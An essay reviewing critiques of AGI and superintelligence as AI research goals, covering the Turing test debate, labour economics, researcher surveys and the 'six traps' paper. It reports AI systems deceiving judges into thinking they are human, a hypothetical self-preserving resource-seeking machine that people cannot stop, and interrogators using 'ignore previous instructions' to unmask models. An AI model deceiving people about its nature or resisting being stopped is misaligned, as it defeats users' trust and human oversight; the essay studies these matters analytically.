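# Is Superintelligence the Wrong Goal for AI Research?

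## The goal of surpassing human intelligence, and five objections to it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about where either begins, and some think AGI has already arrived. Several of the largest AI companies nonetheless name one or both as their purpose, and many people in the field, including some who dread the outcome, measure progress by how close AI has come to them. This makes surpassing human intelligence a north-star goal, meaning a single distant aim that guides a whole field's research. Some critics think the goal is too vague to guide research, while others object because they think AI may well reach it.

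### From Dartmouth to the OpenAI charter

The ambition is as old as the field's name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months studying "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

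The aim at Dartmouth was to simulate human abilities. The idea of surpassing them became explicit a decade later, when the British mathematician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones. The idea is now usually called superintelligence. Its most familiar definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition doesn't specify what the intellect consists of or how it works.

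The term "AGI" has a separate history. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) traces it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The term caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had lost its way in the years of Deep Blue, IBM's specialised chess computer. They wanted more generality, the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn to do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time. She also points out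 that many of the supposedly frivolous narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

The best-known definition of AGI today is OpenAI's. In its charter, which dates from April 2018 according to the software developer Willison, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." and says it will try to build such systems directly. This definition requires systems to outperform people rather than merely match them, but it covers only work that has economic value.

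### Who states the goal now

OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as the chair of its foundation, Taylor (2026), repeated in March 2026 in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. This wording also has legal weight. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they obtained a commitment that directors would consider only this mission in safety and security decisions. The term "AGI", whose meaning experts dispute, therefore helps determine what OpenAI's board may consider in those decisions.

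The emphasis has shifted somewhat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles in April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presents them as less concerned with a future AGI and more with present questions of power. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) quotes Altman's passage there about society coming to terms with "each successive level of AI capability", which describes a series of steps more than a single endpoint.

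Other companies differ in whether they use the term AGI or superintelligence. GovAI's *New Survey*, a 2023 poll of experts on safety practices, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and added Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. Meta has since set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House that AGI was coming very soon but that the goal was the superintelligence after it. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces his remarks and also notes that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term AGI.

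The technology has changed a great deal since much of the criticism appeared. As of December 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks on their own. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, though people still set the research priorities.

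### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Critics of the goal often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then its president, assembled 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the state of the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Alongside the report, AAAI surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

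Salvaggio (2025) reports in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that 76% of those who answered the question about AGI thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Scaling up means training larger models on more data with more computing power. On a second question, about priorities, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

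The numbers are less reliable than they appear in headlines. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The AGI percentages may therefore come from well under 475 people, and from those most interested in the subject. The answers also predate what AI systems achieved in late 2025 and 2026.

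What respondents were asked matters more. Doubting that scaling will work is a judgment about a method. Many of the doubters seem to have had another method in mind, since 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit rules and symbols. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) also reports that most respondents did not support a halt to AGI research, or thought a halt unenforceable. The 77% can be read similarly. An AGI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit would satisfy both options, so those who chose the first were expressing a view about what should come first and how cautiously to proceed, not necessarily opposing the goal.

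*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from the same period, supports the same conclusion. It analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. About 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey did not define AGI. The samples differ and the response rate was only 7.6%, but a researcher can hold both majority views without contradiction, believing that AGI will come and that today's methods won't bring it.

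### Five claims inside the word "distracting"

Salvaggio, one of more than a dozen co-authors of a 2025 paper against treating AGI as a north-star goal, wrote that AGI "distracts from better-defined goals that researchers and policymakers could work to achieve". It's a compact complaint, and a common one. At least five separate claims can stand behind it:

1. The goal has no clear meaning.
2. Progress in AI does not lead there.
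3. Great capability would not bring the effects that people hope for or fear.
4. The goal draws attention and money away from better uses.
5. Better goals exist.

A critic who holds one of these has no obligation to hold the rest, and the evidence that would settle each is different.

One objection is that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no coherent meaning. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that AI researchers hotly debate whether it does. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev argues that with a goal so poorly defined, there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to recognise it on arrival. In its strongest form, though, this objection undermines the others, because if "AGI" means nothing, nobody can say that progress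 is not leading to it or that reaching it would disappoint. Critics who also want to make those claims need a milder version, in which the term has several meanings and each further question must be answered separately for each meaning. Some scholars find the term clear enough to apply now. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a case that current systems already qualify, partly because we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Someone persuaded by that case could still think the industry's money badly spent.

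In November 2026, informed people disagreed about whether progress in AI would lead to superintelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel behind Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded that scaling is hitting limits. Nine days later Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. Even if the Stanford panel is right, the goal might still be worth having, because the attempt could yield useful systems on the way or a different method could succeed where scaling fails.

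An AI system's capability is different from its power to change the world. Capability is what the system can do when tested, whereas power also depends on tools, resources and permission. Capability leads to power partly through diffusion, the spread of a technology into the working practice of people and organisations, which can be slow. A system might outscore every human on every benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems) while hospitals and ministries work much as they did before. The Stanford panel's other headline conclusion, that AI "is not yet paying its way", concerns AI's effects, so it is compatible with either rapid technical progress or none.

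O'Donovan and colleagues' data likewise show that researchers can expect AGI without its dangers being their main worry. When asked what worried them most about AI, about 3% of researchers named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, only 5% named either existential risk or alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 1% did. Each researcher gave only one answer, so the data don't show what else they feared.

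The charge of diversion is about opportunity cost. Investment in AI in the United States reached $285.88 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). But that total covers all kinds of AI, and much of it would presumably have gone into commercial products whatever the laboratories said their ultimate aims were. A critic therefore has to show what the goal itself displaced. In the AAAI poll, 79% of researchers said that public perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality, and 90% said that the mismatch hinders research. Of those 90%, 74% said that hype drives the directions of research, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. This evidence is suggestive at best, because hype about AI is broader than the pursuit of AGI. The charge also doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, since even an achievable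 goal can take more than its share of resources.

The remaining objection is that a better goal is available. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and another co-author of the north-star paper, told Hendrix that she came from work on assistive technology, where the aim is to help people and AGI is irrelevant. In an interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, Rossi makes the related argument that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. Augmentation here means increasing what a person can do, as opposed to automation, which takes over the person's task. Someone could accept that AGI is well defined, close and beneficial on balance and still prefer augmentation, while a critic might be right about everything else and have no better goal to offer.

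### Wrong because reachable

Another objector differs from the rest in thinking that the goal is clear enough, that progress leads towards it and that the effects would be enormous, and wants the field to stop aiming at it for those reasons. The AAAI report sets out the argument in its chapter on ethics and safety, beginning with Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". People find it notoriously hard to specify an objective correctly. King Midas, for example, asked that all he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A highly capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would pursue the wrong thing, and it would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since those help with almost any aim. People might then be unable to stop it.

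A minority of the AAAI's respondents wanted AGI research halted until someone finds a way to control such systems fully. Even OpenAI expressed some of this worry in its charter. The company wrote that late-stage development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

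These objectors and the sceptics about progress may sign the same statement that AGI is the wrong goal, but they want different responses. If AGI is not coming, the remedy is to move money and talent elsewhere, without much urgency. If it is coming, the remedy is restraint, probably soon and probably binding on companies that would rather continue. Each problem that an AI system solves earlier than expected weakens the sceptics' case and strengthens the case of these more alarmed objectors.

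## Critics who reject imitating humans as the target

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and most definitions of AGI use people as the standard. Critics have objected to this since before the term AGI existed. Most of them expect machines to become very capable, and several want machines to exceed people, but they think that copying people is a poor way to get there and that a machine resembling a person is a poor result. They most often criticize the Turing test.

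### Turing's game and how it became a goal

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to say which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later readers simplified this into a contest between a person and a machine, each claiming to be the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, so a machine would need to fool people only three times in ten to fulfil his prediction.

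Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the imitation game well. So he treated success in the game as good evidence of intelligence, without claiming that every intelligent machine would succeed.

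Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, blames later readers for turning this thought experiment into a practical contest. Pioneers such as McCarthy and Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of the problem and never planned to hold real tests. But in 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described experiments with ELIZA, his simple rule-based chatbot, as a "striking form of Turing's test". In the early 1990s the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner started an annual prize for chatbots, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. Minsky urged him in 1995 to "revoke his stupid prize". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that nobody won the grand prize, which Loebner reserved for a program that passed robustly, and that the competition ended in 2020.

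### Hayes and Ford's case against the test

In 1995, at the height of the Loebner contests, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford presented the best-known attack on the Turing test in a conference talk. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* cites a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the test. Hayes and Ford asked what a field would be committing itself to if it accepted that definition.

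AI researchers who made passing the Turing test their goal would be relying on a badly designed experiment. Psychology students learn early not to design a study that succeeds by detecting nothing, and a machine passes the Turing test when the judge detects no difference. That result could mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge asked dull questions. In Turing's original version, where the judge tries to identify the woman, a well-read judge might know that American women tend to use more colour words than men, and look for "crimson" where a man would say "red". Researchers can always find more such differences, so the standard has no fixed end point.

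The test also gives no partial credit. A man imitating a woman would almost always lose if a tenth of what he said seemed unfeminine, so a laboratory halfway to the goal would have no way of knowing it. Hayes and Ford overstated this point a little by reporting Turing's target as success in 70% of games, when he had asked for 30%.

Hayes and Ford's sharpest argument is that the imitation game rewards deception. The players compete, so the machine must persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. It has to hide any inhuman talent and keep track of the impression it is making. One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that anyone who trains for this contest will build "not an artificial intelligence, but an artificial con artist". Judges' expectations also shift. Some Loebner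 judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised, informative paragraphs.

Even if the test were well designed, it would be unclear why anyone would want a machine that could pass it. The world already has plenty of human intelligence, and people value software largely for what it does differently. But every specialised system looks like a failure when compared with a whole person. Critics called expert systems, programs built to reproduce specialists' judgments in one domain, "brittle" because they worked only in that domain, a limit nobody would hold against most other machines. Hayes and Ford thought the field was disowning its own successes by not counting the AI techniques already used in cameras, copiers and cars.

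Hayes and Ford also noted that several pioneers wanted a human-level machine because a faster processor and more memory would then make it superhuman. Hayes and Ford wanted superhuman ability too, but in "artifacts which we can use" to amplify human thought. Their argument therefore has much less force against the goal of greatly exceeding people at particular things than against the goal of matching a person at everything.

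### Whitby's blind alley and French's alternative

Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, argued that the test inspired AI until 1966, distracted its researchers until 1973, distracted mainly philosophers until 1990, and after that was of only historical interest. He blamed readers who renamed the "game" a "test" and took it for a working definition of intelligence, which let them avoid the harder job of saying what intelligence is. He said they also drifted towards building curiosities such as ELIZA, which he compared to statues, when the market wanted tools that fill a gap.

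Whitby's dates weaken the charge that the test harmed research. If it distracted working researchers for only seven years, it had stopped doing so more than two decades before he published. Hayes and Ford also concede that someone who announced passing the test as an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously. Their remaining claim is about how the field judged itself, and they support it with telling examples but no measurements.

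The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that machines would fail the Turing test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. He gives an example in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012). If you put your palms together with the fingers spread, fold down the two middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to part each remaining pair of fingertips, the ring fingers won't separate. A person can discover this in seconds, but a computer would have to find it written down somewhere, and an interrogator could invent thousands of similar questions.

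French advised researchers to stop trying to make computers imitate humans. He imagined a computer that cheerfully admits to being one, declines questions about falling off a bicycle, and offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis. He proposed better challenges, such as finding new links between disease and behaviour, spotting analogies between pictures, and proving new theorems worth publishing for the mathematics alone. He forecast well what would be worth building, since AI systems now prove such theorems and ordinary chatbots come close to the computer he imagined.

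### Birds, aeroplanes and a missing theory

Hayes, Ford and Whitby all draw on the history of flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds. The idea of a flapping wing appears in Leonardo's notebooks and in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Otto Lilienthal based the wings and tails of his gliders on bird anatomy, and at the turn of the century someone patented a flying suit covered in feathers. Hayes and Ford treat this copying as reasonable, because when people know almost nothing about how a thing works, it makes sense to copy as much of it as they can, if only to find out which parts matter.

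The Wright brothers split the problem of flight into separate questions: how to get enough power for the weight, how to produce lift, how to keep the craft level, and how to control its pitch and yaw. They answered these one at a time with box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which birds have. Experiments with artificial wings also led to the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape that generates lift, and only then could people recognise one in a gull's wing. Aircraft now fly at three times the speed of sound, though none can land on a branch.

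In Hayes and Ford's version of the analogy, psychology corresponds to the study of birds, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics, the principles that apply to any wing. Whitby thought AI still needed its equivalent of aerodynamics, an account of intelligence that mentions neither humans nor machines. The analogy is weakest here, because the Wrights could measure lift without referring to birds, but there is no agreed measure of intelligence that leaves people out. Researchers still compare machines with humans partly because they have nothing better, though the comparison may be a poor substitute for such a measure.

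In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reports hearing the flight analogy used for two purposes, about equally often. Some people tell him AI need not resemble human thought, since aeroplanes don't resemble birds. Others remind him that Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flight impossible less than a decade before the Wrights flew, and imply that sceptics about AGI will look just as foolish.

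Brooks partly accepts the first argument. He points out that birds did influence the Wrights, that the winglets on modern jets came from continued study of flying animals, and that people still can't take off from the ground and perch in a tree. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he writes. He rejects the second argument because early aviators lacked one crucial thing, control of the craft in the air, while he thinks AI lacks at least a hundred equally important things. As a compromise, he proposes borrowing from biology wherever it helps and keeping machines similar enough to people that people can understand them.

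### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson bases his criticism on wages rather than engineering. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation from augmentation. When a machine automates a job, an employer can buy it instead of hiring a worker, so the worker's contribution loses market value and more of the gain goes to the machine's owner. A bulldozer, by contrast, augments its driver, whose work becomes worth far more than that of a labourer with a shovel. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation dominated for most of the past two centuries, and cites a more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820.

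Workers have bargaining power because much of what a business needs to know is in their heads, where nobody else can own it. No one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized company, so the company needs many people, who can insist on a share of the income and a say in decisions. Once the knowledge is stored in machines, an owner can buy it, transfer it and concentrate it. A government could still distribute the proceeds of a fully automated economy widely, but the recipients would no longer supply anything the owners needed, so they could do little if the owners later changed the terms. They might not be able to reverse the change by voting either, because concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. Brynjolfsson calls this situation the Turing Trap.

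He argues that three groups push towards it more than is good for society:

- Technologists like to copy human skills because a human skill proves that the task is possible. It also makes a convenient project for a graduate student.
- Managers can slot a machine into an existing process and measure the saving, and labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget.
- Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

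None of them bears the full cost when a town loses its jobs, so the market doesn't correct the bias.

Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating humans is an unambitious use of AI. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, machines would have made unlimited pottery and tunics, repaired carts and performed bloodletting. The Greeks would still have lived far worse than people do now, because most of the value created since then came from new goods.

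In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), three other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, dispute the link between imitation and harm. They argue that automating one person's skill can augment everybody else. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. When phone maps copied that skill, drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could do similar work.

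Their model shows how this can happen. A product requires two tasks, and only skilled workers do the first one well. As an illustration, suppose there are three workers, one of them skilled, and each has two hours to sell and can earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere. Before AI, only the skilled worker is worth hiring. She does both tasks, produces one unit of output and earns between 0.6 and 1. The other two earn 0.6 each outside the industry.

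Now an AI system takes over the first task, and each worker spends both hours on the second, which would yield two units. Splitting the tasks loses 30% of that, leaving 1.4, and the AI costs 40% of what remains. The workers receive all of the remaining 0.84 each, because firms are now short of workers. The two unskilled workers gain 0.24 each, while the skilled one may lose up to 0.16. If all the workers had already been skilled, adopting the AI could have lowered everyone's wages, as in Brynjolfsson's trap.

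This is a good reply to the claim that automation as such hurts workers, but a much weaker defence of AGI. The workers in the model gain because the AI leaves them a task that firms still need people to do. AGI as described in OpenAI's charter would outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it might take over that task too.

The criticism also applies to superhuman AI. Brynjolfsson notes that AGI, taken literally, would combine every type of intelligence and so would not be human-like. But a machine can replace a worker without thinking like one, as long as it does the job at a lower cost. In more recent work, *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit and colleagues object to tests of "autonomous superhuman performance" because they think these tests have an implicit goal of replacing people. Brynjolfsson and Andreas Haupt, in *Position: AI Should Not Be An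 Imitation Game* (2025), want more tests that people and AI systems take together.

Gonçalves doubts that the line between automation and augmentation is clear enough to serve as a guide. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of just replacing cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have, and whether the machines in its warehouses augment the workers or the other way around.

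### Imitation as a way of training

The critics of the 1990s did not foresee how well imitation would work as a training method. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. This is a very literal form of imitation, and it produced the most general AI systems anyone had built. Whitby had expected imitation to be unproductive and wanted a definition of intelligence first, but developers made these systems without one.

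Gonçalves credits this work with showing that models generalise markedly better once they pass certain thresholds of data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He presents both findings as lessons of passing the Turing test, but they are better described as lessons of building language models, which researchers did for many reasons besides fooling a judge. The findings show that copying people works as a method, but they are little evidence for or against making it the goal.

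Training a model only to predict human text also has a limit, because the model gets no credit for an answer better than the one a person would have written. So developers added a second stage, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code that must pass a set of tests. Training then reinforces whatever led to correct results, whether or not a person would have worked that way. This stage helped models surpass human performance on many such tasks. It looks much like the approach Hayes and Ford admired in the Wrights, who pursued a clear functional goal by any means available.

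Game-playing programs had already shown that a machine can succeed without human examples. Brynjolfsson quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said a chess system plays in a "third, almost alien, way", and a computer scientist who attributed its superiority to not having learned from humans. But in language, researchers needed human examples to get started. Brooks's compromise fits both cases better than rejecting imitation outright.

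### What happened when machines passed

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first convincing pass in the three-player format. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes chose the one they thought was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 usable games. Some models received only background information and a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included the old chatbot ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention.

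In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version of the test with 205 new participants. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. A share of 50% means they did no better than guessing.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
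| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Whitby wrote that machines would probably never pass the Turing test, and French wrote that none would in the foreseeable future. French expected questions about bodily life to expose them. In Jones and Bergen's study, however, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, possibly because the models' training text contains many descriptions of such experiences. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or told the person or machine they were questioning to ignore previous instructions. French had a tougher test in mind, with a clever interrogator and no limits. Jones and Bergen used lay interrogators, and they acknowledge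 that experts or much longer conversations might give a different result.

The experiment also answers part of Hayes and Ford's complaint about design. Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they could detect a machine. They picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human significantly more often than the real person, which is a positive finding rather than a failure to detect a difference. Win rates also provide a graded score.

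The GPT-4.5 results strongly support the con-artist argument, and are better evidence than Hayes and Ford had in 1995. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The persona gave the model instructions for how to present itself and no new reasoning ability, yet it raised the overall win rate from 36% to 73%. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

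Passing the Turing test seems to have changed little in AI research, as these critics would have predicted. OpenAI had already deprecated GPT-4.5, Jones and Bergen's highest scorer, by the time they ran the longer version of the test. Passing may matter more outside research. A system that can pose as a person for 15 minutes is useful to fraudsters, political manipulators, and employers whose staff hold short conversations for a living. Whitby saw little practical use for a machine that could pass, although he mentioned dangerous side effects. Jones and Bergen call such systems "counterfeit people", and they found that interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no better at spotting one.

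## Critics who say general intelligence is too unclear to aim at

Researchers who give up on copying people usually aim instead for general intelligence, achieved by whatever means work. Some critics think this goal is too unclear to guide research, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want to replace it with many specific goals. Others would keep a single distant goal that includes superhuman performance and drop only the idea of generality.

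### Six traps

The fullest statement of the complaint is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025). They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, not that the pursuit of AGI created them. They decline to define AGI themselves because its meaning is in dispute.

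People who use the same word may assume they share a goal, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the Illusion of Consensus. They quote the cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that AI researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". They think disputed concepts can still be useful. Disagreement about privacy, for example, lets the idea adapt to new technology, and researchers now understand that fairness has several conflicting mathematical definitions. They object to people citing AGI as though everyone had agreed on what it is.

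A vague goal also makes it hard to design an experiment that could fail, which leads to a trap critics call "Supercharging Bad Science". In one of their examples, researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link specific objects to a more general visual context, without asking whether this resembles what people do when they imagine something. Other researchers build a tool that scores well and present it as a scientific finding, or notice a pattern while exploring and report it as if they had predicted it. If the supposed finding is progress towards AGI, readers have even more trouble working out what the prediction was.

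Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice as purely technical when it is partly political or ethical. Defining "intelligence" is such a choice, as defining "health" is, because it involves judging which abilities are worth having. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that leaves this judgment unstated.

The Goal Lottery is the adoption of a goal because of incentives or luck rather than merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example, because it counts only economically valuable work. They also cite the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring researchers money and reputation even when the scores predict little about real use. Luck played a part in the history of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Researchers neglected it for decades while industry invested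 in expert systems, and it revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to parallel processing had become available. This example doesn't clearly count against AGI, because today's AGI efforts depend on the approach that was neglected. It is a reason to pursue several approaches, but it is little help in identifying a bad one.

Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. A laboratory that promises a general system can put off deciding what the system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers call generality, including the number of tasks a system performs, its capacity to learn any task, its performance on unfamiliar data and the variety of data it accepts. A system might have one but lack another. Vagueness also makes testing difficult, because engineers normally test a product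 under standard operating conditions, and a product advertised for every environment has none.

The Normalized Exclusion trap covers people who have no say in the field's goals. The paper's best-known example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a problem that persisted more than eight years after it was discovered. The trap also covers disciplines such as psychology, whose debates about intelligence AI researchers often ignore, and universities, which have a fraction of the computing power of large companies. The authors argue that AGI makes the exclusion worse because a machine that is supposedly expert in everything makes human experts look dispensable.

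These examples show that the problems are real, but few of them show that the pursuit of AGI makes them worse. The image-recognition failure dates from 2015, when few companies talked about AGI, and researchers have long chased benchmark scores in narrow fields too. Supporting the stronger claim would require comparing research framed around AGI with similar research framed another way, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't do. Generality Debt is the exception, because it arises only when people pursue generality.

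### AGI in a contract

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a precise definition of the term. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces their attempts to define it. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

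Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use this case to illustrate exclusion, and doubt that a profit threshold would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. But the case also complicates their call for more specific goals. A profit target is extremely specific, and an accountant could check it, but it fails because it has little to do with intelligence. A lucrative advertising system might meet it, while a system that solved profound problems might not if nobody would pay for the solutions.

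The companies then tried expert judgment. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

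Two months later the companies announced new terms that didn't mention AGI. OpenAI (2026) explained in April that payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, though neither company said so explicitly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term". He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

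The companies replaced the term AGI in their contract with dates and a cap once enough money was involved. This is good evidence that the term was a poor basis for a contract, but weaker evidence that it is a poor goal for research. A contract needs a yes or no on a particular day, whereas a scientist can start with a rough idea and make it more precise later.

### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations:

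- **Specificity.** Researchers should describe their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language, so that other people can judge whether the goals are worth pursuing and whether a system has met them.
- **Pluralism.** The field should have many goals and many routes to them. In practice, this could mean dividing computing power more evenly among approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI.
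- **Inclusion.** Users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data and people affected by the results should all help to set the goals.

These critics don't reject shared goals on principle. They write that a crisis such as climate change may require strong agreement, but that a research community shouldn't assume it needs a single aim.

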